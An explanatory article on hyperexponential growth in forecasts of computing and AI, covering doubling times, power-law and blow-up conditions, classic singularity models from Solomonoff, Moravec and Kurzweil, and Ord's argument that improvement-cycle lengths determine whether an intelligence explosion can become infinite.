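# Hyperexponential growth in forecasts of computing and information processing

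## What hyperexponential growth means

Hyperexponential growth, also called superexponential growth, eventually overtakes every exponential curve, however steep. Computers have improved roughly exponentially for decades. The best-known example is Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every year and a half to two years. The term "hyperexponential" comes up in technology forecasting because some forecasters expect the world's capacity to process information to grow faster still, with each doubling taking less time than the last. How seriously to take such a forecast depends a good deal on which curve it uses and which quantity the curve describes.

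### Growth in terms of doubling times

The doubling time, meaning the time a quantity takes to double, is the easiest way to tell the types of growth apart.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. A quantity that starts at 1 and gains 1 a year reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three and 8 after seven, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

In exponential growth, the yearly gain is proportional to the size already reached, and the doubling time stays constant. The computer scientist Ed Felten notes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a bank account at 1% interest doubles about every 70 years, and an economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23. Felten adds that exponential growth is common and in itself unremarkable. Computers stand out for their rate of growth, which is about 60% a year if the doubling time is 18 months.

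In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks by the same percentage every year. The doubling time approaches zero but never reaches it, so the quantity is finite at every date. Anders Sandberg reports in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) that the futurist Ray Kurzweil describes computing this way, using the phrase "a second level of exponential growth".

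Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. In the textbook case, the quantity is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. If it equals 1 when ten years remain, it equals 2 when five years remain and 4 when two and a half years remain. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time. In other versions, each doubling takes a smaller share, such as a tenth, so doubling times shrink more gradually, but the quantity still reaches infinity at a definite date.

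Other types are possible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Such growth overtakes every exponential, but it is slower than a double exponential and never becomes infinite.

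The term is also used more loosely, without the "eventually" in the definition. An economics report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses "super-exponential growth" to mean that growth rates have risen significantly over the past 10,000 years. Growth that speeds up from 1% a year to 3% and then stays at 3% has been superexponential in this loose sense, but it will never catch up with steady growth of 4%. Data from a finite period can show that doubling times got shorter, but they can't by themselves show that growth is hyperexponential in the full sense, because that depends on what happens afterwards.

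### Three curves that start alike

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially double at a rate of once a year. The first keeps doubling at that rate, so its growth is exponential. The second's doubling rate rises by 10% a year, so its growth is double exponential. Each doubling of the third takes 10% less time than the one before, which is the gentler kind of hyperbolic growth.

| Years elapsed | Steady pace | Rate of doubling rises 10% a year | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
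|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 85 | 96 |
| 7 | 128 | 990 | 2,750 |
| 9 | 512 | 19,000 | 3.8 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 108,000 | infinite |

The last column reaches infinity because infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years. The first doubling takes 1 year, the next 0.9, the next 0.81, and so on, and these times add up to 10 years. The double exponential also doubles faster and faster, but its doubling times shrink too slowly to have a finite sum. Its fiftieth doubling takes about nine weeks, compared with about two days for the hyperbolic quantity.

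For the first four years, the double exponential is slightly ahead of the hyperbolic curve, and the two never differ by more than 7%. A forecaster with four years of data would need very good measurements to choose between them, and Ord notes that measurements of AI in particular are rough and noisy. Yet by year 10 the double exponential reaches about 108,000, while the hyperbolic curve has no finite value.

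Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when AI would be able to do all the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineer. They did this by extrapolating the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. They used a stricter version that requires 80% success, and started from 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Looking at the same data, Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth and 45% to superexponential growth, while Jurkovic gave 50% and 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to growth that slows down. For the superexponential case, they assumed that each successive doubling takes 10% less time, as in the last column of the table.

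In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist who blogs as titotal calculated when the curve becomes infinite under this assumption. The time it takes is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks, which here is 4.5 months divided by 0.1, or 45 months. By then, an ordinary exponential with the same starting level and first doubling time would have doubled ten times and reached 256 hours. The starting level doesn't affect the date, so a curve that began at a time horizon of a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes would become infinite on the same day.

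That is an odd property for a forecast, though titotal grants that it doesn't make the curve invalid. The curve might work as an approximation over a short period, and Lifland and Jurkovic only used it up to a threshold. The stronger objection is that "superexponential" describes a whole family of curves. Even good evidence of a recent speed-up supports all of them about equally, so a forecaster who picks one has to give a separate reason for that choice.

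### What the forecasts count

Forecasts about "information processing" can refer to quite different quantities:

- the speed of one device, in operations per second;
- performance per dollar, or how much of that speed a given sum buys;
- performance per joule, or how many operations a unit of energy pays for;
- installed computing capacity, the operations per second that all installed machines of a given kind can perform together;
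- effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it;
- AI capability, meaning what AI systems can actually do, usually as scored on some set of tasks.

Growth in one of these need not carry over to another. Installed capacity, for instance, rises when devices improve and also when people buy more of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, in a surge that followed the release of ChatGPT, and have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A rush of orders can produce this kind of acceleration without any change in how fast chips improve, and the acceleration ends when buyers stop increasing their budgets so quickly. Someone who looked only at the run-up to the surge could have mistaken it for hyperexponential growth.

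Different measures of the same quantity, such as the total stock of computing capacity and the amount added each year, can grow at different rates. Epoch AI measures capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that, in the same unit, the world's stock tripled in 2025 while the amount newly installed grew 2.7 times over the year before. If new installations kept growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock would gradually slow to that rate, and its doubling time would lengthen even though the growth rate of installations had stayed constant.

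Electrical power is another measure. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, but its computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer hardware does more computation per joule. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page also reports that the record for power capacity in a single data centre has doubled every 10 months. That figure describes only the largest site in the world, not computing as a whole.

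*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, describes effective compute as software efficiency multiplied by the computation used in training. An algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result therefore doubles effective compute on the same machines. So a forecast of hyperexponential growth in effective compute is compatible with flat growth in chips. However, Ord points out that even a system with unlimited effective compute might do badly at tasks whose results nobody can score cleanly, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

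AI capability is the hardest of these quantities to handle because it has no natural unit. A chess program's Elo rating, for example, is a logarithm of its playing strength, where strength is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly, so their strength has risen roughly exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, but people sometimes conclude from the ratings that progress in chess has been slow compared with other fields. Similarly, the logarithm of a quantity that grows double exponentially grows only exponentially, so whether AI capability is growing hyperexponentially can depend on a scale that the researcher chose for convenience.

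Ord also shows that if a quantity reaches infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm. Switching to a measure that has a ceiling can remove the infinity. For example, a machine's average running time between failures goes to infinity on the day the machine stops making mistakes, but its success rate just reaches 100%. The time horizon can also go to infinity in this way. The AI Futures Project argues that its trend should eventually "shoot to infinity", because at some point AI systems will outperform people on tasks of every length. An infinite time horizon would describe performance on a set of tasks and would not require infinite computing capacity. Better systems could still exist that did the same tasks with far less computation or solved harder ones.

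### Feedback and the word "singularity"

The usual reason for expecting hyperexponential growth is feedback, in which better technology helps people or machines make the next improvement sooner. *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam's obituary of the mathematician, contains an early version of this idea. It recalls a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vernor Vinge, the writer and computer scientist who popularised the term "singularity", remarks in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seems to have been thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a specific mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).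 He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because these activities include designing machines, it "could design even better machines", which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument implies that machines would keep improving, but the shape of the growth curve depends on whether each round of design would take less time than the last and how much better each machine would be, which he did not work out.

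Since then "singularity" has taken on confusingly many meanings. Sandberg lists nine: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, a transition to a new form of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the inflexion point of a logistic curve (an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens), and infinite progress in finite time. Some of these are nearly opposites, since people who mean the inflexion point expect growth to slow down soon, which those who mean accelerating change usually don't.

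Only infinite progress involves a literal infinity, and Sandberg writes that "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the last moments of a collapsing universe. Sandberg worries that critics hear the word "singularity", think of the mathematical kind, and dismiss everything else on the list as unphysical. He compares growth models to theories of gravity, which also contain points where a quantity becomes infinite. Physicists take those points as a sign that the theory no longer applies there, and they keep using it elsewhere. By this reasoning, a good fit up to some date still counts in a hyperbolic model's favor, and its infinity means only that something the model leaves out must take over before that point is reached.

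Felten argued in a post that a literal singularity has no theoretical basis and that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows superexponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that the second claim seemed mistaken, because human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He fully agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, so they disagreed only about whether growth has been hyperexponential for a time. Christiano thought the important question was whether it could be so again for long enough to matter, and he asked whether technology still has room to bring economic growth to 10% a year, or to 100%.

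## What a model must assume to grow faster than exponentially

Most models of hyperexponential growth express the feedback from a technology to its own improvement as an equation. The simplest version is

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the level of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the time scale. The returns exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds its own growth. With r = 1, twice the capability means twice the speed of improvement, and with r = 2 it means four times the speed. Economists use equations like this for the growth of knowledge, and several recent models of AI that helps to build better AI have borrowed the form from them.

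### The power-law equation

Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives the curve. If r = 1, growth is exponential: A = A₀e^(kt), with a doubling time of (ln 2)/k. For any other r, the result is

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) − (r−1)kt

When r is below 1, the right-hand side increases over time, and A eventually rises as a power of time. It follows a straight line if r = 0, the square of time if r = 0.5 and the thousandth power of time if r = 0.999. Even the thousandth power eventually falls behind every exponential. When r is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time

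T = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r−1))

The left-hand side is then a negative power of A, which is zero only if A is infinite. So the curve has a finite-time singularity at T.

Under the power law, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each takes half as long, and growth follows the textbook hyperbola. Lifland and Jurkovic's assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time corresponds to an r of about 1.15. The table shows how the date of the singularity depends on r for a technology whose first doubling takes two years.

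| r | Type of growth | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 | never |
| 0.5 | square of time | 1.41 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 1 | never |
| 1.01 | hyperbolic | 0.993 | 290 years |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 0.93 | 30 years |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 0.71 | 6.8 years |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 0.5 | 4 years |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled his surprise that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 was enough to produce a singularity. As he moved the exponent back towards 1, the singularity moved further into the future but never disappeared.

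Exponential growth in this equation requires r to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge solution. Sandberg describes an argument by the economists Hakenes and Irmen that r must be 1 because a plausible law of knowledge growth has to hold for all time. If r is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a future date, and if r is below 1, it was zero at some date in the past. Sandberg rejects the requirement that the law hold for all time, since a simplified model can be useful without doing so.

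### The condition for reaching infinity

Some of these results depend on the choice of a power law. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f is any positive function. The proportional growth rate is then f(A)/A, and growth is hyperexponential if this rate rises without bound as A increases.

A singularity takes more than that. Since A rises at speed f(A), a small climb of dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

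T = ∫ dA/f(A), integrated from A₀ to infinity

A becomes infinite in finite time only if this integral converges, in which case its value is the date when that happens. Ord calls convergence the blow-up condition. Under a power law, every hyperexponential curve meets this condition, which can give the false impression that all hyperexponential growth does.

With f(A) = A log A, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. If u = log A, then du/dt = (dA/dt)/A = u, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. A therefore follows a double exponential, A₀^(e^t), which is finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, so that f(A) = A(log A)², the same substitution gives du/dt = u². This is the power law with r = 2, and log A becomes infinite at t = 1/log A₀. Any power of the logarithm above 1 also produces a singularity. Moravec also tried multiplying A log A by the logarithm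 of the logarithm, and then by further layers of logarithms. Each layer added another exponential to the solution without producing a singularity.

Whether an equation has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it makes anything grow over a range that matters. A log A, which leads to no singularity, is larger than A^1.01, which does lead to one, for every A between about 3 and 10^281. The equation without a singularity therefore produces faster growth across that whole range, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Whether a singularity occurs depends entirely on how f behaves at arbitrarily high levels, so, as Ord points out, measurements over a finite range can neither establish a singularity nor rule one out without strong assumptions about f.

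The equation does not have to hold exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves that a singularity follows if the speed of improvement stays above kA^r, for some r greater than 1, at every level of A past some threshold. Conversely, it proves that A is finite at every date if f fails the blow-up condition and the speed stays below f(A) times a factor that may vary over time but is bounded over any finite period.

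If r could be any number, growth would be unlikely to fall in the narrow range between exponential and singular. Ord argues that such growth is less contrived when the two parts of A log A have different causes. For example, if A is the number of AI systems doing research, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. But he concedes that duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of this range.

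### Solomonoff's growing research community

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff applied this kind of feedback to computing. He imagined machines as capable as human scientists joining the computer science community. The larger community would make computing cheaper, so the same money would buy more machines.

Let c be the size of the community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Solomonoff's two equations are

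dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

R is the rate of spending on machines, scaled so that at R = 1 a year's spending buys, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when people do all the work, so the constant a is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173 a year. Doubling the size of the community halves this doubling time to two years.

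The equations combine in two steps. Since dx/dt = acx, dividing it by dc/dt removes time and leaves dx/dc = ac/R. Integrating from the starting point gives x = 1 + a(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation gives

dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

For large c, the term in c² dominates, so the community grows like a power law with r = 2, and there is a singularity for any positive R. The blow-up integral gives 4.5 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01. Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, which Sandberg repeats. The difference of about a tenth of a year affects nothing else. A budget a hundred times larger shortens the time to the singularity by less than a factor of five. The budget affects the timing, but the feedback between c and x causes the singularity.

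Solomonoff's own scenario used R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million a year from then on would lead to the singularity in 11 years. In the exact solution, the community doubles in 5.3 years, grows tenfold in nearly ten, and reaches a hundredfold about one year later, six weeks before the singularity.

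Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he still expected a growth factor of at least 100 over those 11 years. He worried that computing costs might not keep falling, since their decline until then had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits.

A larger community may duplicate more of its own work, but this alone doesn't remove the singularity. If research speed rises only as c^λ, with λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, the same two steps show that c eventually grows as a power law with r = 1 + λ, which is still above 1. The singularity disappears only if each further doubling of computing power also gets harder quickly enough. Solomonoff's equations leave that out, but later models of research with diminishing returns include it.

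### Moravec's computers that produce knowledge

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999) leaves out budgets and uses only two quantities, the world's knowledge W and computer speed V. It assumes that equal additions to knowledge multiply speed by the same factor, so V = e^W in suitable units. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, then W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law.

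Now suppose that computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Speed then obeys dV/dt = V², which is again the power law with r = 2. Moravec considered it most realistic that people keep working at the old pace while computers gradually overtake them. That gives dW/dt = 1 + V, with the solution

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

where t is negative and the singularity is at t = 0. This curve looks like Moore's law for most of its history. Let one unit of time be the old doubling time, the one that people working alone would maintain. Ten of these units before the singularity, speed is only 0.1% above the exponential trend. Three units before, it is 14% above. Computers start to contribute as much as people just one unit before the singularity, when speed is twice what the old trend would have given. So if the old doubling time is two years, infinity is two years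 away at the point of parity. In such a world, a long record of steady exponential growth would be poor evidence that it would continue.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) assumes that AI improves exponentially while its engineers are human, then switches abruptly to the power law with r = 2 once it is as capable as they are. As an illustration, Kendiukhov assumes that processor performance doubles every 18 months and that a human brain is 100 times more powerful than the AI of 2019. AI then reaches parity after 10 years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later, around 2031. He calls this a lower bound, partly because computing power equal to a brain's does not automatically make a machine as intelligent as a person. His most useful point is that the observed trend can't show how the speed of progress depends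 on the engineers' intelligence, because that intelligence doesn't vary while every engineer is human. The trend is therefore as compatible with an r of 1.1 after parity as with an r of 2.

Moravec himself called V = e^W "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent innovations that multiply one another's effects, such as a better sorting algorithm, a more efficient processor design and a new type of circuit. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through a growing stock of it may take more and more computation. He therefore tried weaker assumptions and found that growth still reaches a singularity if speed rises only as the exponential of the square root of W, or even as W². He suggested that speed could rise as W² if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. With people still contributing, the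 solution is then W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. If V = W, growth is merely exponential.

The cryptographer Hal Finney, in a message quoted in the mailing-list reply *Re: Hans Moravec*, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Suppose knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of computing power (V). If V = e^W, then dW/dt is an exponential function of W, and the model still reaches a singularity. If V = W², then dW/dt is only proportional to W, and growth becomes exponential. Finney's objection is therefore strongest against the V = W² version, which is more modest and more believable.

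### Kurzweil's exponentially growing resources

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil derived double exponential growth from a weaker feedback. He assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. These two assumptions alone give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. He thought the first assumption was conservative, since innovations often multiply computing power instead of adding to it.

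The acceleration comes from a third quantity, N, the resources that society spends on computing. Kurzweil assumed that N grows exponentially on its own, at a fixed rate g, so N = N₀e^(gt). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources multiplied by power per dollar:

dW/dt = c₂NV = qe^(gt)W

where q = c₁c₂N₀. Dividing by W shows that the proportional growth rate of knowledge is qe^(gt), which rises exponentially. Integrating gives

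ln(W/W₀) = (q/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

and taking the exponential of both sides gives a double exponential for W. Some copies garble this formula. The one on Kurzweil's site multiplies out to an exponential of t², and Sandberg's survey prints it that way too. That is a far slower curve. Kurzweil's later appendix, The Singularity Is Near's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, derives the double exponential.

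The feedback within this model has an r of exactly 1. All of the speed-up comes from N, so if spending on computing levelled off, knowledge would go back to growing exponentially at whatever rate it had reached. Jafari and colleagues' converse theorem also applies here and rules out a singularity, because the outside factor e^(gt) is finite at every date and f(W) = W fails the blow-up condition.

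Kurzweil also derived double exponential growth from network effects. He argued that a network such as the internet becomes more valuable to each user as it grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its size. The total value for n users is therefore proportional to n log n, which is less than the n² that Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed. If the growth of knowledge includes a similar network effect, then dW/dt = W + W log W, and the solution is a double exponential.

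The argument concerns the value of a network to its users, and applying it to the speed of discovery takes a further step. It also depends on the exact power of the logarithm. If the value to each user rose as the logarithm to the power of 1.1, the singularity would return, and the general idea of weak network effects gives no obvious reason to choose a power of exactly 1.

Kurzweil rejected a singularity mainly on physical grounds. Ord quotes him from a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, where he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite information processing, from a finite world". This is a good reason to expect some limit, but not to prefer a double exponential to a hyperbola. A double exponential also passes any given finite limit at a definite date, so in a finite world both curves must fail at some point, and the argument gives no reason to think that either fits better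 until then. Kurzweil himself did not expect the limits of matter and energy to become relevant this century.

Sandberg objects more directly that it isn't clear why the resources N should grow at a fixed rate when knowledge could increase the economy and population that supply them. If knowledge does increase N, he argues, the singularity returns. Suppose N rises as W^0.1, so that ten times the knowledge brings only 26% more resources. Then dW/dt is proportional to W^1.1, and the curve is hyperbolic. Sandberg writes that any positive feedback would do this, which is slightly too strong. If N rose only as log W, dW/dt would be proportional to W log W, and growth would still be double exponential. But his objection is hard to avoid on Kurzweil's own account, which holds that society devotes more resources to a technology as it becomes more cost-effective and that the growing power of technology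 makes the economy grow. The equations omit both of these feedbacks from knowledge to N.

A model can grow faster than exponentially even if none of its parts would do so alone. In Kendiukhov's model, AI and economic output each grow at a speed proportional to the product of the two. If either were held fixed, the other would grow exponentially. When both grow, they reach infinity at a finite date. Michael Kremer's model of population and technology works in a similar way.

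### Assumptions that the models share

The singular models need returns to keep increasing along the whole path, so r must stay above 1 throughout, not just today or on average over the past decade. If r drops below 1 at some level of capability and stays there, growth beyond that level is slower than exponential, whatever happened before. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating r from logged data by measuring how the speed of improvement changes with capability, but such data can only cover the levels already reached. Randomness makes r even harder to estimate. When Kendiukhov added random shocks to his equation, moderate shocks could make hyperbolic growth look exponential, and with large shocks some simulated runs had not taken off after 200 periods, twice as long as the same equation needed without shocks. Kurzweil's first model doesn't need increasing returns to knowledge, but it makes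 an equally demanding assumption that resources will keep growing exponentially for as long as the forecast runs.

All these equations also assume that feedback is instantaneous. Better computers speed up research immediately, with no delay to design a chip, build a factory or train a system. In Solomonoff's model, machines join the community as soon as somebody pays for them. The equations leave out the generation time, which is the time one round of improvement takes. A minimum generation time would rule out a singularity.

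A model must also assume that no scarce input lies outside the loop. Capability must either produce more of every input that research needs or keep growing with the existing supply. If progress also requires experiments that take a fixed amount of time, or materials whose supply grows slowly, those inputs may limit its speed however many machine researchers there are. Jafari and colleagues model this with a cap set by the scarcest of three inputs: electrical power, memory bandwidth and the rate at which data can move in and out. A fixed cap on these inputs rules out a singularity only if f, which in their model describes how well a system turns inputs into further improvement, fails the blow-up condition. In the mathematics, at least, a system that kept finding much better uses for the same power could reach a singularity despite the cap.

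The last shared assumption is that there's no ceiling on capability. Ord shows that subtracting a term that starts tiny and grows with A is enough to turn an explosive curve into one that flattens. The term can be far too small to detect in early data, so a good fit to hyperbolic growth isn't evidence that there's no ceiling. A high ceiling also makes little difference to growth well below it. Suppose growth in Solomonoff's model slows in proportion to the room left under a ceiling of 10,000 times the human community. The singularity disappears, but with R = 0.1 the community still becomes a hundred times larger within 11 years, only about two days later than without the ceiling.

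## Why the length of each improvement cycle matters

The equations so far leave out the generation time, which is the time it takes to design, build and deploy an improved system before it can help create the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that self-improvement can't reach infinity unless the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough.

### Growth in rounds

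Starting from A = 1, the power law with r = 2, dA/dt = A², has the solution A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If improvement instead comes in rounds, and each round adds the square of the capability at its start, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and then about 10 trillion. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, so this is double exponential growth. It has no singularity, because each round adds a finite amount and capability is therefore finite after any finite number of rounds. There would be no singularity even if each round added e^A, which grows far faster than A².

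The results differ because the continuous equation compounds gains infinitely many times before t = 1, while in the stepwise version a gain has no effect until the round ends. Shorter rounds narrow the difference. If each round lasts 0.1 units of time and adds 0.1A², capability at t = 0.5 is 1.8, close to the 2.0 of the continuous curve. At t = 1, where the continuous curve is infinite, capability in the stepwise version is only 6.1, but it passes 26 million six rounds later.

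Continuous equations therefore work well when rounds are short compared with the period of interest. Ord's example is feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long, which listeners often don't notice. In AI development, many rounds take months or years.

At AI companies, the stages of improvement overlap, because researchers keep finding better algorithms while a model trains. The result still holds, since it depends on the delay rather than on discrete steps. Ord also considers smooth growth in which the speed of improvement depends on what capability was a fixed time T ago. Capability was finite throughout the last stretch of length T, so it can grow by only a finite amount in the next, and the same is true of every later stretch.

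### The two conditions for a singularity

Generation times need not stay fixed, since better systems may get through their rounds sooner. Ord proves a theorem for this case. If capability rises in rounds, with a finite gain in each, growth has a finite-time singularity exactly when

- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total, and
- the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

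If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises above its starting level plus that total. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains don't, infinitely many rounds fit in before a certain date, and capability passes every finite level by then. Ord calls the requirement that the generation times have a finite total the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.

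A toy case that Ord credits to Solomonoff meets both conditions. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, computers are 64 times as fast after four years, instead of infinitely fast, and their speed then doubles every month. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

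As in Moravec's equations, a singularity requires only quadratic growth in computer speed over successive generations, not exponential growth. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and each generation's length shrinks in proportion, the generation times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. With a linear speed-up, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. That sum grows very slowly but has no limit, so there is no singularity.

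If generation times shrink too slowly, larger gains per round can't produce a singularity. Ord compares two extreme processes. In the first, generation times fall as 1/n, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from A = 1, this process reaches a number with 620 digits by t = 2.1, but it never has a singularity. In the second, generation times fall as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to A. This process has a singularity at about t = 100.6, although one unit of time earlier A has grown by only about 460.

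### Generation time and doubling time

Doubling time equals the length of a round (the generation time) divided by the number of doublings per round, so a one-second round that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. That makes doubling time useful for detecting hyperexponential growth but unreliable for predicting a singularity. The table uses the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42 from above and assumes that each round takes a year.

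| Round | Capability at the end | Growth factor | Generation time (months) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 42 | 7 | 12 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1,807 | 12 | 1.1 |

The doubling time heads towards zero, but capability never becomes infinite, because the generation time stays at 12 months.

The same goes for Ord's earlier example of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on. With continuous compounding, after ten years capability would be doubling in less than two days, but it would still be finite. Doubling times also shrink on any approach to a singularity, so someone who sees them shrinking still has to find out whether the rounds of improvement are getting shorter or only more productive.

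### How long rounds take in practice

AI can contribute to its own improvement in many ways, and a round of improvement can take anywhere from seconds to decades. The table combines rough estimates from Ord and from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

| Improvement | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| A better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions | seconds |
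| Fine-tuning an existing model | days to months |
| Training a new leading model from scratch | about three months |
| Bringing new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips | many months |
| Building a new chip factory | years |
| Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips | decades |

A new chip design that existing factories can make avoids the delay of refitting them, but someone still has to print the chips.

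The fastest rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may make some progress, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. In a small example, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 AI models worked on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, for training a small language model. The best run, by Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days. Its score after 24 hours corresponds to about 41%, so the remaining 7.7 days added only about as much as the first day.

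Forethought expects developers to focus first on the fastest kinds of improvement and move to slower ones as the gains run out. In that case, the generation time that matters most could get longer as AI advances. Forethought also thinks the slowest loop is the most likely to sustain acceleration by itself. It gives very rough probabilities of 80% for AI and robots that build more chips and 50% for AI that improves software.

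Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge body of data, is the slowest step in the software loop. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, whereas a singularity would require it to shrink. Longer runs let developers use more computation without buying more chips.

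A very long training run is wasteful, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve together by a factor of g a year, and a run has to finish with the chips and algorithms it started with. The best length is then 1/ln(g) years. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and computation per dollar by a factor of 1.35, so g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms made ten years of progress each year, the formula would give about one month. Faster progress would therefore give developers a reason to shorten their runs.

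AI could also make it easier to shorten each cycle. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that an algorithm that needs half as much computation can train an equally good model in half the time. Its median estimate is that software efficiency must double five times for the pace of software research to double. A sixth doubling would halve the training time, so the whole cycle would take half as long. By this reasoning, retraining makes acceleration only about 20% slower, because each halving of the cycle takes six doublings instead of five.

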